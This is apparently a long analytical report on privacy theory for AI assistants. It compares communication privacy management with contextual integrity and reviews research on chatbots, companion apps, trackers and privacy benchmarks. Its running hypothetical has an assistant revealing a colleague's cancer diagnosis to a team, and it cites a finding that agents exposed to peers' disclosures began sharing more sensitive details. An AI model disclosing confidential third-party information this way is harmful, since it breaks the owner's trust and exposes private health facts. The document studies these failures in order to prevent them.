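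Repairing a breach of confidence depends on the information's owner knowing that it happened and whom to confront. If a colleague offers Ana sympathy about her treatment, she can trace the disclosure to Ben. But if Ben's AI assistant had mentioned the treatment to another person's assistant while arranging a meeting, Ana might never find out, and she and Ben would have no chance to talk it through.

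### Sharing without deciding to share

People usually tell a secret deliberately, but online they hand over information about others as a side effect of doing something else, and few would describe this as betraying a confidence. Kamleitner and Mitchell (2019) point out that people who download an app often volunteer access to data that others might rightly claim, such as contacts, pictures and conversation logs. People who use a listening device like the Amazon Echo agree to the monitoring of everyone around them.

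Kamleitner and Mitchell argue that protecting another person's privacy takes three steps, which Hussain and colleagues summarise as realisation, recognition and respect. People must realise that data is being transferred, recognise that someone else has a stake in it, and then act responsibly. Ben could fail at any step. He may not realise that connecting his messages gave the assistant Ana's diagnosis. He may realise it but think of the messages as his own. Or he may know that Ana would object and connect them anyway, because the assistant saves him an hour a day.

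The distinction is useful because each failure needs a different remedy. A warning helps someone who hasn't noticed the data flow, but not someone who has noticed and doesn't care. Hussain and colleagues report a study by Franz and Benlian (2022) which found that making people more aware of the consequences of sharing could reduce what they disclosed about others. That suggests inattention is at least part of the problem. But awareness may not be enough when sharing is convenient and the other person is absent, and a warning may stop working once someone has seen it many times.

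Hasan and colleagues (2023) developed a scale to measure how much people value other people's privacy. Hussain and colleagues describe it as a measure of prosocial behaviour (behaviour that benefits others) in matters of privacy. Such a scale could help to distinguish careless users from indifferent ones. A high score would still be weak evidence of how someone behaves, for the same reason that confidants' reports of their own discretion are weak evidence.

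Group photographs raise the same difficulty, except that nobody is clearly the original owner. Everyone in the picture has some claim to it, but whoever holds the phone can upload it alone. Hussain and colleagues cite a classification by Liu and Biczók that distinguishes improper sharing, storage and processing of such data. Improper storage includes uploading and tagging a picture of someone who doesn't want to be publicly exposed, and improper processing includes analysis that reveals a relationship nobody meant to disclose. Ordinary gossip involves only sharing, but an assistant with access to a photo library could do all three. The person in the picture may have objected to only one of them, or had no chance to object.

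Screenshots are closer to Ben's situation, because they copy a private message in the sender's own words. Shore and Prena (2025), in *Platform rules as privacy tools*, write that society has normalised using screenshots to secretly capture and share private messages, and that they enable people to violate each other's expectations of privacy. Even if the practice is normal among those who take screenshots, the people whose messages they copy may not welcome it. Shore and Prena argue that CPM should treat platforms as makers of privacy rules too. In an experiment with 307 people, they varied whether a proposed messaging service held users accountable for screenshots and how far participants trusted the platform. Treating platforms as rule-makers makes sense, because the design of a service that lets people copy messages silently already partly determines how permeable its users' privacy boundaries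 are.

### Human practice as a standard for assistants

If an assistant copied what confidants do on average, it would usually keep a secret that someone had told its user directly. It would be less careful where nobody had stated a rule, and it would share contacts and photographs with little consideration. Owners do not accept this standard for their own secrets, and they blame the confidant, sometimes without having stated any rule. What owners ask for and reasonably expect is therefore a better guide for an assistant than what confidants do, which is at most a minimum to exceed.

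Even as a minimum, Salerno and Slepian's 26% is easy to misuse as a benchmark for assistants. It covers the whole time that a confidant has known a secret, which may be years, whereas a test of an assistant normally measures failures per task. Suppose an assistant revealed a particular secret in only 2% of the tasks where it was relevant. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would reach 26% after 15 such tasks, and an assistant that handles someone's mail could get through 15 in a week. A single failure can also reach more people, because most indiscreet friends tell somebody in conversation, while Ben's assistant is writing to the whole team.

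The averages also mix disclosures that an assistant should never imitate with some that it perhaps should. Salerno and Slepian suggest that people who reveal self-harm may be trying to get help for the person, and that others may reveal a secret to prevent harm to a third party. They list bonding with the listener and forgetting who knows what as other possible reasons for future research to examine. Training an assistant to match the overall rate would not teach it which reasons are good. Exceptions for danger need a separate moral argument, because the fact that people revealed 30% of the self-harm confided to them doesn't show that they were right to reveal it.

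Confidants also have motives for discretion that software lacks. Nguyen and Slepian (2022), in a review of research on revealing secrets, list increased closeness among the outcomes of being a confidant. A confidant who repeats a secret may lose that closeness and look disloyal to others. Ben has both at stake on Friday, but his assistant does not, and Ben may not read the message before it goes out. Designers would have to deliberately build in the restraint that relationships create between people.

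People can often tell what a friend would want without being told, and this ability is worth copying. Most owners of information rely on it, since so few state rules. Ben has seen how Ana spoke about her illness and knows which colleagues she trusts, but little of that is in his messages. An assistant that can't judge such a case can ask him, and he won't feel that his loyalty is in doubt, as he might if a friend set conditions.

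These numbers are not evidence of a universal human norm. Salerno and Slepian recruited online panels in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they expect results to differ across cultures. Their own laboratory ran the replications. Venetis and colleagues' pilot used college students, whose secrets, and the people they keep them from, may differ from those of a middle-aged patient. A family that shares news of illness freely and an office that keeps it private could both be following their own rules.

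The assistant should leave Ana's diagnosis out of Friday's message. Ana made a clear request, she has done nothing that anyone would want to punish, and her colleagues can plan around her absence without knowing the diagnosis. Ben might still tell his wife that evening, as many people would, but that is his decision and his responsibility.

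## How contextual integrity differs from boundary management

Many offices have an unwritten rule against announcing a colleague's illness, and it would apply to Ben even if Ana had asked nothing of him. Contextual integrity (CI), the theory behind most privacy tests of AI agents, starts from such social norms. CPM starts from what Ana wants and what she and Ben have agreed. Messages that are wrong under one theory are usually wrong under the other, but for different reasons. Occasionally, an assistant that followed one theory would violate the other.

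### Five parameters and a test for exceptions

Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Security cameras record things that anyone nearby could have seen, so theories that protect only secret or intimate information could not easily explain why people object to the cameras. Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of separate spheres with their own principles. She argued that spheres such as medicine, education and friendship also have their own norms about information.

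Her article describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal in a context, and norms of distribution determine where the information may go next. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) uses friendship as an example. Friends may tell each other about their emotions, their politics and perhaps their sexual history, but they shouldn't pass on what they hear to a third person. It was therefore appropriate for Ben to hear Ana's news, but not to repeat it.

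Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) describes norms with five parameters. The first three are the subject of the information, the sender and the recipient, each acting in a role such as patient, doctor or colleague. The fourth is the type of information. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes. Under confidentiality, for instance, the recipient may not share it further. Other principles include consent, need, sale, and reciprocity, in which information flows both ways.

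Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that an account of an information flow is incomplete without all five parameters, using the example of a video camera in a public place. People can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the footage, so the camera removes reciprocity even if everything else is the same. Defenders of the camera may leave out this difference when they point out that any passer-by could see the same people.

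The right-hand column below shows the tuple (an ordered list of five values) for Ben's request to his assistant. The middle column shows his earlier conversation with Ana.

| Parameter | Ana tells Ben | Ben's assistant tells the team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana, a patient | Ana, a member of the team |
| Sender | Ana | Ben, her confidant, through his assistant |
| Recipient | Ben, a colleague she trusts | Their other colleagues |
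| Information type | Her diagnosis and the date of her treatment | The same, if the message gives the real reason |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | At Ben's request, without Ana's consent |

Their conversation is unproblematic under CI, which doesn't treat sharing information as a violation in itself. The message to the team breaks a workplace norm about health and the confidentiality under which Ben learned the news. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a nearly identical example of an invasion of privacy, in which co-workers learn an employee's medical history.

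A flow that breaks an established norm is only a prima facie violation, which means it is wrong unless someone can justify it. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise among many interests. But always deferring to custom would mean rejecting every useful novelty, so her book adds a procedure for evaluating exceptions. The evaluator describes the flow and its context, fills in the parameters, and finds the norm that the flow breaks. The evaluator then considers who gains and who loses, how the flow affects moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the context.

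Those purposes are the most distinctive part of the test. Doctors have to report certain diseases to health officials, even when a patient wants them kept confidential. Nissenbaum accepts this because it supports the values of healthcare, which include preventing contagion, and not because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. In most cases the same reasoning favours discretion, because patients who expect leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's.

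Suppose Ana collapses at work and Ben tells the office first-aider about her treatment. The first-aider is a colleague, so Ben has broken Ana's rule. CPM would classify this as a confidentiality dilemma but wouldn't determine what Ben should do. CI's test supports the disclosure because it benefits Ana and serves the purpose of medical care. Friday's message fails the same test. The team needs to know who will be absent but not why, and people who can't trust their confidants will stop asking them for lifts to the hospital.

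Both cases are easy. In harder ones, the evaluator has to rank the purposes of a context, and Nissenbaum acknowledges that people disagree about these purposes. For example, some think doctors should respect whatever a patient chooses, while others think doctors have a duty to steer the patient's choice. The test provides no weights that would resolve such a disagreement.

### Where the theories diverge

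Under CPM, Ana makes the rule, while under CI it comes from the society or group she belongs to. The two theories overlap somewhat, since Petronio counts culture among the criteria behind people's rules, and Nissenbaum allows that a norm may be implicit and known only locally. But custom matters in CPM because it influences what Ana wants, whereas in CI her wishes count to the extent that her group's customs allow for them.

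This makes CI depend more on someone's judgment of what is normal, and an assistant's judgment can drift. *Got a Secret?* (2026), which studied AI agents in groups, found that agents exposed to their peers' disclosures became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable. An assistant that inferred the office's norms from a chat full of medical anecdotes might likewise decide that it could share Ana's diagnosis. Nissenbaum could reply that a few indiscreet messages do not establish a norm, but the assistant may be unable to tell whether a norm is established. Ana's own rule would stay the same however much her colleagues talked about themselves.

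The theories also differ on who may change a rule. In boundary management, Ana can relax her own rule just by saying so, and Ben can ask her to. Contextual integrity relies on social norms, which no individual can change so easily. A patient, for example, can't veto the reporting of an infectious disease. Norms shift as a society does, and justifying an exception requires an argument about interests, values and purposes, which Ana might lose.

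CI's standard formula has one place for the subject, but Ben's message concerns two people, because he wants to explain his own absence as well as Ana's. If each had a separate tuple, Ben's would be acceptable, since an employee may tell his team where he is going. But he is going to the hospital with Ana, so the same disclosure also reveals something about her. Hussain and colleagues' distinction between primary and secondary subjects is one way to deal with this. CPM already allows for such overlaps. Petronio and colleagues describe collective boundaries to which every member may contribute private information, but that doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail, as the quarrel between Jamie and Quinn illustrates.

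Time is central to CPM, in which people set, break and revise rules. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, describe a CI analysis as focusing on a snapshot of the norms, even though norms evolve. A snapshot can still include conditions about time. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, describes how Barth and colleagues expressed norms from legislation in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The rule "Not until Ana has told the manager" could easily be expressed in it. But Barth and colleagues' framework takes the norm as an input and doesn't cover how Ana and Ben arrived at their rule.

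Finally, the theories differ in what counts as a failure. In CI, a flow that breaks a norm without adequate justification is a violation whether or not anyone finds out. CPM is mainly about boundary turbulence, which happens between people. If Ben's assistant mentioned Ana's treatment to another person's assistant and nobody noticed, it would be a violation under CI, while under CPM there would be a broken rule but no conflict to explain. Conversely, Ben could follow every custom of the office and still hurt Ana, because she expected more of him than custom requires.

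CI can also account for failures to tell. One of Nissenbaum's transmission principles is entitlement, under which a person has a right to know something. CPM leaves open whether friendship entitled Sam to hear about the affair, and this principle offers a way to approach that question.

### When custom and the owner disagree

Suppose Ana is ill and has asked her friend Ben not to tell her sister, although local custom lets friends tell a person's close family about an illness. A simple CI check would allow Ben to tell the sister, because a tuple with her as recipient matches the custom. Under CPM, telling her would break a linkage rule.

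Whether the two theories disagree depends on why the custom exists. If people tell relatives because they assume that patients would want it, the custom has an unstated exception for patients who object, as Ana has, so both theories forbid the message. They disagree only if the community believes that relatives may hear the news whatever the patient says. Even then, the custom allows Ben to tell the sister but doesn't oblige him to, so he can comply with both theories by keeping quiet.

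A custom that imposed a duty would create a real conflict. If Ana's cancer were hereditary, her sister might have a claim to know, like the sister of the gene carrier whose husband broke his promise. Unlike CPM, CI offers a test for weighing that claim against Ana's wishes and the value of being able to confide in a friend. But the decision would be Ben's to make after careful thought, perhaps after pressing Ana to tell her sister herself. The sister's claim would not justify his assistant including the news in a message about something else.

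In the opposite case, custom forbids telling colleagues anything about Ana's health, but she would accept a message saying she has "a medical appointment". On a strict reading of CI, the message is a prima facie violation because it gives health information to colleagues. Under CPM, her permeability rule allows it.

Consent could reconcile the theories here too. A norm against discussing a colleague's health usually applies only to discussing it without permission, and if Ana had told Ben she didn't mind the phrase, he would have permission. CI and CPM would still lead to different conclusions about a workplace that banned the subject even with consent. Such a ban could be reasonable, because one person's openness may put pressure on everybody else to explain their absences. An analysis under CI can include the effect on those other employees, whereas CPM is mainly about the people who share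 the information.

But Ana hasn't said that she would accept the phrase, and Ben and his assistant can only guess. Under CPM the decision is hers, which is little help until somebody asks her. *Say Something Else* (2026) is more practical as a starting point. It proposes that an agent should work out how much information is sufficient for the purpose of the message. "Ana and I will both be away on Friday" is sufficient for planning the work. It leaves out the reason Ben asked for, so the assistant should tell him that and suggest that he check with Ana. Ana can't make her colleagues forget a diagnosis, but if excessive caution leaves them curious, or even suspicious that she is skipping work, she can correct that later.

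### Expressing a rule and having authority over it

A defender of CI can object that the contrast is largely an illusion, since in both cases a transmission principle could include Ana's wishes. Nissenbaum lists "in confidence" among these principles and thinks the possibilities are endless. She even suggests that the designers of an app for friends might justifiably make the subject's consent or control the principle for every flow, which is very close to CPM.

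Comparing the parts of the two theories strengthens the objection. Linkage rules, which govern who else may know, restrict the recipient. Permeability rules, which govern how much may pass, restrict the type of information. Ownership rules, which govern who may decide, can become transmission principles that name the person whose permission Ben needs. Everything Ana told Ben would fit into a set of tuples, and software that checks tuples could enforce it.

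CI's parameters seem able to express Ana's rule, so developers who already use them don't need a second set to record it. But the parameters don't determine who has the authority to make the rule. In CI, Ana's request binds Ben because people in their society generally keep confidences, whereas in CPM it binds him because the news belongs to her.

Suppose everyone in Ana and Ben's office talks about illness and nobody takes requests for secrecy seriously. Under contextual integrity (CI), the presumption would favour this custom, and Ana would have to show that the interests, values and purposes involved justify departing from it. Under communication privacy management (CPM), she would not have to make that case. Ben also has a duty to respect the condition he accepted, whether or not Ana owns the information. A defender of CI could derive this duty from a general norm that people keep their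 promises. But Ana and Ben decide what the promise covers, so an assistant can't apply that norm without finding out what she asked for.

Renegotiation is harder to represent in CI. A tuple can specify that Ben may mention the hospital if Ana agrees, but it doesn't include Ben asking her, Ana replying "yes, but not until Monday", or Ana changing her mind the following week. It also leaves out what they owe each other after a breach. CPM treats these exchanges as a normal part of keeping information private. An assistant that stored only the current rule would not know whom to ask when the rule didn't cover a case, or whose message could change it. If Ben wrote "it's fine, she won't mind", the assistant would need some reason not to treat that as Ana's consent.

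CI works better when the people concerned have made a bad rule. If a family hides child abuse, for instance, someone applying CI would consider who benefits from the silence and who suffers. But CI has its own weakness, because powerful people often decide which practices become established. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may find her trust in established norms naive, and hopes that the same evaluation of benefits and harms will expose "the tyranny of convention". A test that only checks whether a message matches a norm omits this evaluation, so it can't expose a bad convention.

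### How language-model research applies contextual integrity

Researchers applied CI to language models before assistants could read a user's mail. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, a 2022 paper, argued that a change in any of CI's five parameters can change what people expect. It also warned that people judge what is appropriate using context beyond the text of a conversation, and that an observer without that context cannot do the same. Ben's assistant lacks that context for much of what passed between him and Ana.

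Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that most later work has adopted CI's template without its substance. They compared nine works on chatbots and agents with four tenets from Nissenbaum's 2019 article. Seven of the nine specified all five parameters. Only one, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others treated it as preventing leaks, minimising data or complying with the law. They judged that none of the nine used genuine privacy norms or mentioned the procedure for evaluating exceptions.

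The nine works used laws, survey answers, general instructions such as "share minimal information", or the judgments of a few people in place of norms. One relied on eight annotators and another on a subgroup of its own authors. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that the law can permit privacy violations, such as photographing a stranger on a train. Preferences also differ from norms, since patients may dislike disease reporting even though it serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that models' answers can change when researchers reword a question or reorder the options, and that none of the nine works accounted for this.

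The criticism of what these studies claim to measure is fair, but it weakens their findings less in easy cases. If a test shows an assistant telling colleagues about a cancer diagnosis, the result is useful even if no one first analysed the purposes of the workplace. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that their objections do not make existing work obsolete, and that researchers may borrow parts of CI if they are careful about their claims. The choice of standard matters a great deal in the case of Ana's sister, though. If a benchmark is based on average survey answers, an assistant could score well for sending a message that Ana had expressly forbidden, because most respondents would accept it.

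As a remedy, they recommend that academics, officials and industry professionals deliberate about norms and the information flows that break them. Such a group could agree on a default for health news at work, but it couldn't review each message Ben sends.

General-purpose assistants make the problem worse, because the same system moves between contexts all day. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, point out that developers of earlier systems knew the application in advance and could choose protections to suit it. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models, and more than three-quarters proposed methods meant for any kind of use. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also meant for any kind of use. The review covers what users send to a model, not what an assistant sends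 to other people, but Ben's assistant has the same difficulty because it handles his work, his friendships and Ana's illness in one session.

Other researchers think norms are the wrong target, or at least an incomplete one. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) argues that general norms miss the nuances of individual preferences. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that users in the same context may accept different levels of disclosure. By contrast, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu complain that researchers mistake preferences for norms. Both complaints may be justified, since a survey average can be a poor guide to what a society considers right and to what any one person wants. But the preferences in the two personalization papers are those of the assistant's user. If Ben is relaxed about sharing medical news, an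 assistant that adapted to him would be worse for Ana than one that followed the office's customs.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for reducing contextual privacy to whether an output contains items from a list that a model generated in advance. Its method trains agents on people's judgments of real agent responses and the reasons they gave. Including reasons is an improvement because they can show whether an annotator objected to the recipient, the level of detail or the lack of consent. But the judgments are still preferences by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's standard, and an annotator who never knew Ana can't supply her rule.

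Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) use both contextual integrity (CI) and communication privacy management (CPM) in *It's My Agent, Not Me*. They started with 60 scenarios in which a disclosure breaks a privacy norm, each written as a CI tuple, and generated nine versions of every disclosure by combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. Each of the 169 participants took the position of sender, data subject or recipient and marked which versions were acceptable. Guo and colleagues borrowed the idea of a personal privacy boundary from CPM and defined it as the point where a disclosure becomes unacceptable to a particular person.

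One participant imagined a friend's AI agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent trauma. The participant accepted the general versions and rejected the more detailed ones, although the scenario as a whole broke a norm. This closely resembles Ana's willingness to accept "a medical appointment", and it shows how a norm can be used to identify a risky disclosure while the person concerned decides how much of it is tolerable. But the participants made their judgments alone, without having to agree on a rule with a co-owner or revise one after it failed, so the study leaves out the part of CPM that is hardest to fit into CI.

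## Whether telling an assistant about someone is itself a disclosure

Ben's assistant could read Ana's diagnosis before he asked it to write to anybody. If the assistant, or the company that runs it, is another co-owner of the news under CPM, Ben may have let Ana down before the team heard anything.

The question of disclosure needs separate answers for the assistant and the company that provides it. The communication scholar Philipp Masur distinguishes horizontal privacy, which people manage with friends and other individuals, from vertical privacy, which they manage with companies and governments. On social media, the friend and the platform are clearly different parties. Chiu and Foote (2026) apply the distinction to chatbots and point out that a company creates and runs the chatbot, so whatever a user tells it also enters the company's systems. Ben's horizontal relation is with his assistant,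 and his vertical relation is with its provider.

### What users tell chatbots about other people

People gave chatbots other people's details well before assistants could access an inbox. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) analysed 5,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The users had agreed to share their data in return for free access. One of them was the journalist who pasted in other people's WhatsApp messages. Users who wanted help with correspondence often copied in private texts and emails word for word, especially ones about work and money. One user asking for a recommendation letter included a student's courses and a score, and another described a girlfriend's video and asked who was in the wrong.

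A detection program flagged personally identifiable information in more than 70% of the conversations, but this figure doesn't measure how many exposed a third party, because the program also counted the names of organisations, and many personal names came from stories and role-play, where they may be fictional. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to count quoted emails and messages using labels assigned by GPT-4, but dropped the category because fewer than 70% of the labels they checked were correct. Their study therefore shows that users paste in other people's words, but not how often. They also warn that a free research service may attract unusually sensitive requests.

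Newer studies found similar behaviour. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) noted that users may reveal details about friends or relatives without their knowledge. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) described relationship conflicts to chatbots, often while using them for something unrelated. In a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above email.

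Some users protect the people they talk about. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one user who masked other people's faces in photos and another who gave them pseudonyms. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees said nothing about anyone that would be upsetting to say to that person's face. These users could choose each detail as they shared it, whereas Ben chose only once, when he connected his inbox, and that choice covered messages nobody had written yet.

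### Whether an assistant can be a co-owner

Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 people aged 18 to 44 who used AI companions, chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI that are designed to act like friends. Ten of them mainly used Replika. Many thought a companion was safer than a friend because it had no connection to anyone they knew, and one saw "no risk at all" of it telling somebody. One interviewee said the user, Replika and the company shared ownership of the information, while another said it belonged to the user alone. Most did not think the AI was conscious or acted on its own, but one was content for the companion to keep "her own experiences" and share them as it saw fit.

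Chiu and Foote call this sense of sharing "simulated co-ownership". Users apply the rules of friendship to software that can't help set those rules or take responsibility for breaking them. Users manage the boundary alone, although it feels like a joint effort.

Ma and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They interviewed 17 people, mostly in China and the United States, who had had romantic relationships with AI, and examined the 14 platforms these people used. One woman posted intimate conversations online and then cried because she had not asked her AI partner first. The chatbot told her that she could post general updates but that some things should stay between them. Another woman hesitated to send a photo until her chatbot told her it would not store the image. Ma and colleagues conclude that CPM's principles of co-ownership and coordination also operate in these relationships,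 and that the AI is "a novel type of co-owner".

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Ma and colleagues write about agency that participants perceived, while Chiu and Foote deny that the software has any. If ownership in CPM is a feeling, a user who feels that an AI partner shares ownership of the information does have a co-owner of a sort. But a co-owner also has responsibilities, and Chiu and Foote have the better argument on that point. A friend who promises not to keep a photo can delete it, whereas the chatbot's answer about the photo was only generated text, and the company's systems determined what happened to the file. Ma and colleagues recognise this problem when they describe AI partners as both trusted insiders and proxies for the platform.

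Chiu and Foote are less convincing about memory. They argue that a companion's exact and lasting record prevents people from renegotiating what they have shared. Yet some of their interviewees deleted conversations from a companion's memory, which nobody can do with a friend's. Meng (2024), in *From Interpersonal Privacy to Human-Technological Privacy*, counts this as an advantage of technology, since deletion can cut a link that would be almost permanent between people. The interviewees mostly distrusted the company, and one assumed it would keep a copy of whatever the user deleted. Several feared losing their chat history more than the company collecting too much. Ana would probably worry more about the collection, since she gets no benefit from an assistant remembering her illness.

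Neither study interviewed the people whom users had talked about. The AI partners' apparent rights came from their users' attachment to them, and Ana has no relationship with Ben's assistant. In a case study about a chatbot called iSoph, Mooradian argues that a conversational agent raises the privacy risks of a personal relationship even if nothing reaches its developer or anyone else, because users respond to it as if it were a person in ways they can't fully control. That gives Ben a reason to be careful about what he types, but it doesn't explain what happens to Ana either, since she never talks to the assistant.

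*Remini* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people reminisce together, interprets CPM more generously, so that when people share private information in a group that includes an AI, every member becomes a co-owner and has to negotiate the rules. Participants worried about mentioning family and friends in front of the chatbot. But the participants were at least present, and the chatbot processed their conversation only when they called on it. Ana had no such control, and she couldn't negotiate with a group member she didn't know about.

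Ana also has more to fear from Ben's assistant than users of companion apps have from theirs. Klitgaard and Fessler (2026) found that people's judgments about privacy depend partly on where the recipient is in their shared social network, which they seem to use as a guide to how harmful further spread would be. A companion app has no contact with a user's friends, so its users' sense of safety is understandable. But Ben's assistant can write to the whole team, the people Ana wants to keep from finding out.

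### The company as recipient

Meng argues that CPM needs adjusting before it can describe how people manage privacy with technology. Closeness gives a human confidant a reason to protect a secret. Software forms no social ties, so in Meng's account legal ties, mainly privacy policies and data protection law, take their place. Users can't negotiate a privacy policy individually, so they have to rely on governments or campaign groups to press for better terms. Meng treats technology as a property of "technological actors", such as Google or Uber, and not as an actor itself, which means the provider of Ben's assistant can be a co-owner but the assistant can't.

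Meng elsewhere departs from this view, listing a passenger's phone and a remote server among the parties privy to a ride request. If phones could be co-owners, Ana's text to Ben would have made both their phones co-owners. It makes more sense to count only parties that can use the information for their own ends or be held responsible for its misuse, which excludes the phones and includes the company. Meng reviewed 108 articles published up to 2021 and reasoned about which of CPM's assumptions would still hold, but didn't test the conclusions on anyone.

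Ben has stronger legal ties to the provider than Ana does, because he accepted its terms and could cancel his account. Ana has never dealt with the company. Apart from whatever protection general data protection law gives her, she depends on her social tie to Ben, which means relying on a friend's promise instead of a contract.

People do seem to judge chatbots that pass on information much as they judge human confidants. *"I just shared your responses"*, an experiment by Sannon and colleagues, used CPM to study conversational agents that pass on users' answers. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the experiment regarded unauthorised sharing by a chatbot as a violation similar to sharing by a human, particularly when advertisers were involved.

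In their own study of smart-home assistants, Zhang and colleagues asked 412 people in China to rate privacy risks from 1 to 7, and interviewed 40 of them. The average rating was 4.59 when data stayed on the device, 4.66 when the assistant's provider received it and 4.85 when other companies did. The paper calls these companies "third parties", a term this report uses differently. Interviewees described sharing data with other companies as a betrayal. One spoke of an assistant that gossips with advertisers, and another compared the provider to a bodyguard who invites strangers into the house.

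The jump is statistically reliable but small, at less than a fifth of a point. People rated even data that never left the device above the middle of the risk scale, so they did not see the assistant as neutral storage. Anonymisation only partly reassured them, since for four of the five kinds of data they still rated anonymised sharing with other companies as riskier than keeping the data on the device. But they were rating risks to themselves, and the study left out situations involving several people's data. Ana might place the jump earlier, when the data reaches the provider, since she has no relationship with that company either.

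Other studies that use CPM have also concentrated on users' own information:

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vitak, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary regulation processes and privacy concerns with (non-)use of voice-based assistants* | 11 focus groups with 65 US adults, both users and non-users | Attitudes to voice assistants depended partly on the features of the device |
| *Chatbots or Humans* (2023) | Online experiments in China and the United States on customer service | People's intentions differed between chatbots and human agents, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it |
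| Javadi, Kordzadeh and Garcia (2025), in *Negotiating Privacy in Chatbots* | Interviews about customer-service chatbots | Unclear data practices and sharing with outside companies made people disengage |

Javadi and colleagues also introduce the term "system-assumed co-ownership". The term fits the provider's position in Ben's case, where a company gets access to Ana's news that she never offered it.

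The companion users' confidence in AI is not typical. In two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 participants, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found that consumers trusted a brand less when they disclosed information to AI rather than to a human. The consumers inferred that the AI would share the information with a larger audience, and felt more exploited as a result. Both groups may be right, since the companion users were thinking about gossip among people they knew, and many people inside and outside a company could see the information without any of those acquaintances hearing about it.

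The suspicion about companies has some basis. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with the data they sent out. The policies of Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark each named some outside recipients but omitted Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that received the readable text of conversations. The policies of Claude and OpenRouter, by contrast, listed a broad set of the outside companies present on their websites. According to *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), when a chatbot's web page loads another company's tracking script and the user submits a prompt, the tracker can receive information about the conversation along with details that identify the user.

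These measurements cover only chatbot websites, so they don't prove that an assistant connected to a mailbox exposes Ana's messages in the same way. But they suggest that Ben could read a privacy policy carefully and still not learn who receives her news. Her hospital is in a different position because confidentiality laws bind licensed clinicians but, as *Engagement-Optimized Care* notes, do not apply to chatbots.

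### Whether Ben has already broken Ana's rule

Ana asked Ben not to tell the others at work. Ben can connect his inbox to an assistant without literally breaking that request, unless he uses a work account whose contents their employer can inspect. But Ana probably expects him to take some care outside work too, and how much care he owes her depends on what kind of thing the assistant is.

If the assistant is a tool, connecting it is no more a disclosure than filing Ana's message in a folder. Ana sent the news through a messaging service herself, so she accepted that some software would handle it. Ben would be responsible for anything the assistant wrote, as if he had typed it. But the assistant, unlike a folder, can combine a diagnosis with a calendar entry and send the result to the team, so Ben has to supervise it much more closely. The comparison also leaves out the provider, which may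 hold a copy of whatever the assistant reads.

Treating the assistant as a confidant demands more of Ben. He would have told somebody new about Ana's health, so he should have asked her first. He should also have asked everyone else who had ever written to him in confidence, which would make connecting an inbox practically impossible. And if the assistant later broke Ana's confidence, she could confront only Ben. The comparison is still useful in one respect, because a confidant, unlike a folder, has to know the rule in order to keep it. Ben should therefore tell the assistant to leave Ana's health out of anything it writes.

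If the assistant is a channel to a company, whether Ben has disclosed anything depends on whether Ana's message leaves his device, who can read it, and what else the provider may do with it. Ben could try to find out all three. One of Ma and colleagues' participants ran her AI partner locally. If Ben did the same and nothing left his device, no company would receive Ana's news, although someone who sees the assistant as a confidant would still say that Ben had told the assistant.

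With a cloud service, the provider resembles a stakeholder in Petronio's sense, since it needs some access to do its job. But it does that job for Ben, without Ana's agreement. Whether this is a disclosure is even harder to say if the same company already hosts his mail. Turning on its assistant then lets the company use her message in a new way but gives it no new information, and CPM, which is mostly about who knows what, covers little of that.

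The company is the best candidate for co-owner, because it can use information, make commitments about it and break them. Ben has therefore probably disclosed Ana's diagnosis to the company without breaking the rule she gave him. This is much less serious than telling the team, and she might not mind, since nobody at the company is likely to know her. But he has not asked her, and he can avoid the question if the assistant lets him exclude their conversation.

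Ben may never have decided to disclose anything. CPM describes disclosure as a choice, but if Ben connected his inbox to the assistant in January and Ana wrote to him in March, the assistant gained access to her news when she sent the message, which she thought was going only to him. Ben could hardly have warned her about a message he didn't expect, but he could have mentioned the assistant when he replied, and she could have told him the rest by phone.

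## Whether language models recognise co-owned information

Ben's assistant can take Ana's wishes into account only if it recognises that the material is partly about her. Hussain and colleagues built IDP-Bench, released in June 2026, to test this recognition separately. They gave language models short stories in which someone is about to share data about several people, then asked who was involved, whether the data was co-owned and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

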